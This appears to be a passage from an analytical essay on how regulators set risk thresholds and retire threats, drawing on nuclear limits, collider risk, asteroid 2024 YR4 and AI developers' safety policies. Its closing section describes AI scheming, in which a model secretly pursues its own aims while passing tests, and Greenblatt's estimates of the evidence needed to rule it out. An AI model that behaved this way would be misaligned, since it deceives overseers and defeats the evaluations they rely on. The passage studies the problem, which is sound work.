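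A regulator can publish a limit like this before anyone builds the plant, so the owner can't pick one that suits the result. Engineers can also check much of the arithmetic, because pumps and valves fail often enough for people to count the failures.

The main weakness is that one number can't suit disasters of very different sizes. British regulators set a limit of one in a million a year for certain radiation accidents, which would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent calculated that the regulators would need a limit below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year to be equally strict about an accident that killed everyone.

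AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, without quantifying the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, finds that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right worry but is too vague to enforce consistently. Regulators couldn't simply copy the nuclear numbers, because people tolerate some hazards more readily than others, as ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, accepts in its official account of tolerable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never agreed on a tolerable level of risk for AI, and that this lets developers borrow the vocabulary of safety engineering for claims nobody can verify.

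### A limit on expected deaths

Regulators could instead limit the expected number of deaths, the measure that Kent applied to colliders. The highest acceptable probability is then:

limit on expected deaths / deaths if the disaster happens

With a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and 8 billion people alive, a disaster that would kill everyone must have a probability below 1 in 8 million. One that would kill 8 million people could have a probability of up to 1 in 8,000.

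This puts large and small disasters on the same scale and makes people state openly how many deaths they would accept. Kent guessed that most people would have tolerated fewer than about ten certain deaths for the Brookhaven collider. A limit of ten would lower the acceptable probability to 1 in 800 million.

The weakness is that the answer depends heavily on what people choose to count. Kent also roughly estimated the lives that would be lost if the Earth ended now, including everyone who might live over the next billion years, at 10¹⁷. Keeping the expected loss below 1,000 lives then requires a probability below 1 in 100 trillion. After allowing for a possible error in the argument itself, an analyst could hardly ever defend a figure that low for something new, so nobody could retire a pathway to extinction.

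Another objection is that a limit on deaths ignores the benefits of taking the risk. Kent thought this partly fair, but pointed out that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible, and the physicists had claimed the risk was negligible.

### The value and cost of further study

Analysts can also compare the cost of learning more with the cost of deciding now. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pathway is open, and that leaving an open pathway unguarded would cause $20 billion of damage on average. Safeguards that would prevent all of it cost $100 million. Dropping them today would save that $100 million but add $200 million in expected damage, so it makes sense to keep them.

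Now suppose a $10 million study would settle whether the pathway is open. There is a 99% chance that people could then drop the safeguards, and a 1% chance that they would still have to pay for them:

$10 million + (1% × $100 million) = $11 million

The study saves $89 million on average, but it would waste $10 million if officials kept the safeguards regardless of what it found.

This approach helps people decide what to do next, which a limit does not. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* similarly recommends weighing costs and benefits to decide where limited money will reduce risk the most. Kent thought Brookhaven had missed this kind of opportunity, because more theoretical work, perhaps with some cautious early experiments, could almost certainly have tightened its bounds a great deal.

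Its weakness is that people have to guess the numbers, including how good the study is. If the $10 million study would miss half of all open pathways, relying on it would cost about $110 million on average, more than keeping the safeguards would.

### A burden on whoever creates the risk

Governments can forbid an activity until whoever creates the risk shows that it is acceptably small. The case for this is that developers usually know their products best and can afford to test them, while the people a mistake would kill have rarely agreed to take the risk. Such a rule also removes the incentive to avoid looking for dangers. Britain's agriculture ministry could reassure the public about beef without doing feeding experiments because nobody required it to do them first.

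The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection, that precautions create risks too. If regulators keep a new medicine off the market until its makers have proved it safe, patients it would have saved may die. A country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal. Applied literally, the rule forbids both the activity and the precaution. Sunstein argues that people miss this because they apply the rule only to the dangers they have in mind. He does accept a narrower rule for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people also consider the drawbacks of the precautions.

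A developer who has to show that a risk is acceptable needs a limit that defines what counts as acceptable. The burden of proof can't replace that limit, because it only determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

### One danger, different verdicts

Suppose a physics experiment has a 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people, and a chemical plant has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 100. Officials value preventing a death at $10 million, and another study of either danger would cost $5 million.

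| Standard | Experiment | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1 in a million a year | Passes | Fails |
| No more than 1,000 expected deaths a year | Fails, with 4,000 | Passes, with 0.002 |
| No further study is worth its cost | Fails if a study could change the decision, because $40 billion a year is at stake | Passes, because only $20,000 a year is at stake |
| Whoever creates the risk has shown that it is acceptable | Fails if the only evidence is one untested calculation | May pass if similar plants have long accident records |

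Supporters of the experiment would quote the first row, and opponents would quote the second. For a possible extinction, the limit on expected deaths is easier to defend because it accounts for the number of people at risk. Officials should still choose the limit before they see the estimate.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers routinely and publicly retire threats. On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid initially estimated to be 40 to 90 metres wide. It had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 and could have severely damaged the area around the impact. The estimated chance passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning (Space Daily, *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold*, 2026).

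On 18 February the estimate reached 3.1%, the highest NASA had recorded for an object that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28%, and to 0.004% before the end of the month, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The European Space Agency (ESA) made its own estimates, which peaked at 2.8% and ended at 0.001%.

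The chance of a hit rose before it fell because of how astronomers calculate it. They can't measure an asteroid's path exactly, so they work out the range of places where it might be on a given date. Imagine the range as a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely and the Earth somewhere on it. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1.3%. Better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. If more observations shorten the line to 100,000 kilometres and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

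ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this as a well-understood pattern. The 3.1% estimate was not a mistake. If astronomers' estimates are reliable, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3.1% should turn out harmless.

The asteroid then faded from view with a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, and most people expected to wait until 2028 for another look. But astronomers found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to see it. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that the asteroid will pass more than 20,000 kilometres from the Moon. The new measurements were precise, but according to NASA it mattered even more that they nearly doubled the time over which astronomers had observed the asteroid. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth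 object 2024 YR4*, notes that they rule out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

### How asteroids leave the list

ESA removes an asteroid from its risk list only when it can exclude every possible impact in the next 100 years. ESA's *Objects removed from Risk List* gives the dates of 855 removals between April 2022 and 17 November 2026. NASA's *Removed Objects* describes a similar rule for its own list. The standard is so strict that ESA kept one asteroid on its list until November even though the chance of the impact in question had never been more than about 1 in 11 billion. But keeping an asteroid on a list takes little effort, and ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) reports that 2,221 are still on ESA's.

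Expensive action has a much higher threshold. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets out the triggers that the world's space agencies agreed on in 2017 and the reasons for each. The warning network alerts the world when an object more than 10 metres wide has over a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The agencies chose 1% as a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late. Planning on the ground begins if an object more than 20 metres wide has over a 10% chance of hitting within 20 years. The asteroid 2024 YR4, which was going to miss the Earth, set off the warning but never came near the 10% threshold, so nobody had to plan an evacuation.

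Human threats are harder to retire than asteroids because an attacker who finds one route closed can look for another. Astronomers in any country can check the measurements of an asteroid's orbit, whereas weapons programmes hide their work. Each new observation also narrows the estimate of the same orbit, but by the time a year-long laboratory trial of AI models ends, newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Astronomers have made the same kind of forecast for thousands of objects and compared many of those forecasts with what happened, and nobody has such a record for engineered pandemics. No company loses money while an asteroid stays on the list, so none has a financial reason to push for its removal.

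Even astronomers can retire the risk of impact only for asteroids they know about. On 15 February 2013, they were tracking 2012 DA14, which they knew would miss the Earth, when a previously undetected asteroid about 18 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk.

### Verdicts between alarm and retirement

In late 2004 the asteroid Apophis had some chance of hitting the Earth in 2029 or 2036. Astronomers had ruled out the 2029 impact by 2006 but could not rule out the 2036 impact until 2013, according to SMPAG. Between 2006 and 2013, neither "dangerous" nor "safe" would have described Apophis well, but astronomers could say which impact they had excluded and keep checking whether the other was possible.

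Analysts of human threats can do the same if they write down three things with each verdict: the assumptions it depends on, an expiry date after which it lapses unless someone renews it, and its *reopening triggers*. A reopening trigger is an observation, named in advance, that puts the pathway back under study. Here are some invented examples:

| Verdict | Assumptions | Expiry | Reopening triggers |
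|---|---|---|---|
| Closed for now: amateurs can't cause a large outbreak with today's AI models | Models give no more help than those in the last trial, and suppliers screen customers | Six months | A new model does much better on related tests, or a large supplier stops screening |
| Closed for certain actors: criminals can't exploit a weakness in some encryption | The attack takes mathematics that only a few governments can do | One year | Someone publishes the method, or an AI model works it out |
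| Watched: a new kind of laboratory service might let amateurs skip difficult steps | Misuse would show up in orders before it did harm | The next annual review | Customers nobody can identify start placing suspicious orders |

A verdict of *closed for now* means that a pathway fails under present conditions. The verdict's expiry date should depend on how quickly those conditions change. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that an assumption behind the verdict becomes false without anyone noticing. The chance that the verdict is out of date is about 11% after six months and 38% after two years. Keeping it below 10% would require renewing the verdict every five months. Anthropic's February 2026 policy uses both a schedule and triggers. It requires regular Risk Reports, plus a new discussion of the risks whenever the company releases a significantly more capable model.

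*Closed for certain actors* is the right verdict when, for example, the evidence covers novices but not experts. People tend to drop the qualification when they repeat the verdict, so the report's title should include it. The list of assumptions should include how the actors who have been ruled out might get help, since an amateur can hire an expert or buy a service. The expiry date should reflect how fast the ability is spreading. If only the best closed-weight AI models can do some kind of hacking, the recent record suggests that in about six months anyone will be able to download a model that can do it.

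*Watched* means that the evidence is too weak either to close the pathway or to justify expensive safeguards. Someone collects specific data until a set date, when officials have to decide again. This works only if the warning would come early enough to act on. In 1989, infections in other species were a better trigger for reopening the question of BSE than human cases, which would have come too late. For the same reason, watching is a poor plan for an open-weight AI model, which its developer can't recall. A watched pathway also needs a budget and a named person to check the data, or it has in effect been retired without anyone deciding to do so.

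A trigger should restart the study of a pathway without automatically bringing back every safeguard. If reopening a pathway takes little money and effort, officials will tolerate some false alarms, and analysts will have less reason to explain away a worrying result. Retirement can be gradual too, as when the American government relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA in stages.

### Who should judge

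Physicists are best placed to estimate the chance that a collider will destroy the Earth, but they have no special authority to decide what chance everyone else should accept. Kent complained that laboratories were leaving that decision to the personal standards of the scientists they chose to consult. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, thought that nobody could separate the risk people will accept from how they perceive it. The UK government also advises officials to find out what worries the public and why, alongside the technical analysis.

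Specialists without a stake in the result should check the estimate itself. Anthropic's February 2026 policy sets sensible conditions for these reviewers. They must understand how tests of AI can mislead and have no financial interest in the company, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. But Anthropic selects the reviewers, and its chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision. The reviewers can criticise a release in public but can't stop it. The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusion.

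### What reviewers can publish

An attacker can learn what to fix from an explanation of why a pathway fails. If reviewers report that a group with a certain budget would fail because it lacked one instrument, the next group knows to buy that instrument. Reviewers therefore can't always publish the evidence that would convince people.

The simplest answer is for the developer to publish a report with the dangerous details redacted. Readers can still check which actors the claim covers, how long it applies and whether the visible steps support the conclusion. They can infer that the developer is willing to defend the claim in public, but they learn nothing about the hidden steps. They should also ask why the developer hid them. Anthropic lists public safety, trade secrets, contracts and privacy as grounds for redaction, and a company could use any of them to conceal a weak argument.

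A developer can also clear outside reviewers to read the full version. Under Anthropic's policy, these reviewers get a report with only the redactions the law requires and have 30 days to comment publicly. They have to say whether they disagree with the company and whether the material it hid from the public affects that disagreement, so readers can learn that a redaction matters without seeing what it covers.

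How much an approval should reassure people depends on how often the reviewer would approve a flawed report. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a report has a serious flaw. If the reviewer approves 90% of sound reports and 30% of flawed ones, approval lowers that chance to about 8%. If the reviewer approves 90% of both, the chance stays at 20%. Approval from a reviewer who has publicly criticised the company is therefore more convincing than approval from one who never has.

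In a classified review, officials can compare the argument with intelligence that few companies have about what attackers have tried. This may be the best way to judge a pathway that involves a foreign weapons programme. But the public usually gets only a sentence or two, such as the American agencies' assurance in late 2026 about new discoveries affecting encryption. From these, people can infer what officials want them to believe, and perhaps that someone has looked, but they can learn more from what officials do. For example, Britain's bans on cattle offal in 1989 were better evidence of what the government thought about beef than its ministers' statements were.

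Even when a review is secret, the exact claim, the level of risk, the expiry date and the number of reviewers who disagreed can usually be published. Some triggers may have to stay secret, because an attacker who knew them could avoid setting them off.

### A standard that present methods may not reach

A pathway may stay open because nobody knows how to collect the evidence that would close it. One example is *scheming*, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims while behaving well in tests. In early 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much evidence a company would need to rule out scheming by an AI that could outperform top human experts at virtually any job done on a computer.

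Greenblatt started from a limit of 0.25% on the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe during its lifetime, though he had some sympathy for 1%. He thought it only about 15% likely that the AI's design, its behaviour and experiments on similar systems would all give encouraging results. Even if they did, he would put the chance of scheming at around 3%. Getting from 3% to 0.25% would take further evidence, or safeguards, that favoured safety by about 13 to 1.

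Some of that could come from safeguards that work even if the AI is scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a company could not reduce the risk tenfold this way without falling hopelessly behind its rivals. Even a tenfold reduction, from 3% to 0.3%, would leave the risk slightly above the limit.

A scheming AI would be trying to pass the tests, so repeating them would add little reassurance. The company would need a different kind of test that the AI could not fool.

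These figures are one person's judgement, and Greenblatt said that people's estimates of scheming depend heavily on their starting estimate. Someone who began at 2% would need only an eightfold reduction. A looser limit, such as 5%, would also be easier to meet. But he thought the company would probably still have to protect its AI from theft by the most capable governments, and he did not expect any company to manage that within four years.

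He also did not think a relatively careful company should always stop if it couldn't meet the limit, because less careful rivals would carry on and the company would lose the chance to reduce the risk from their systems. He therefore worried about researchers building tests that could support a safety case but would not change what anyone did if the results showed danger. He preferred work that might produce clear evidence of danger, and he advised people who disagreed with him to write down in advance what evidence would change their minds.
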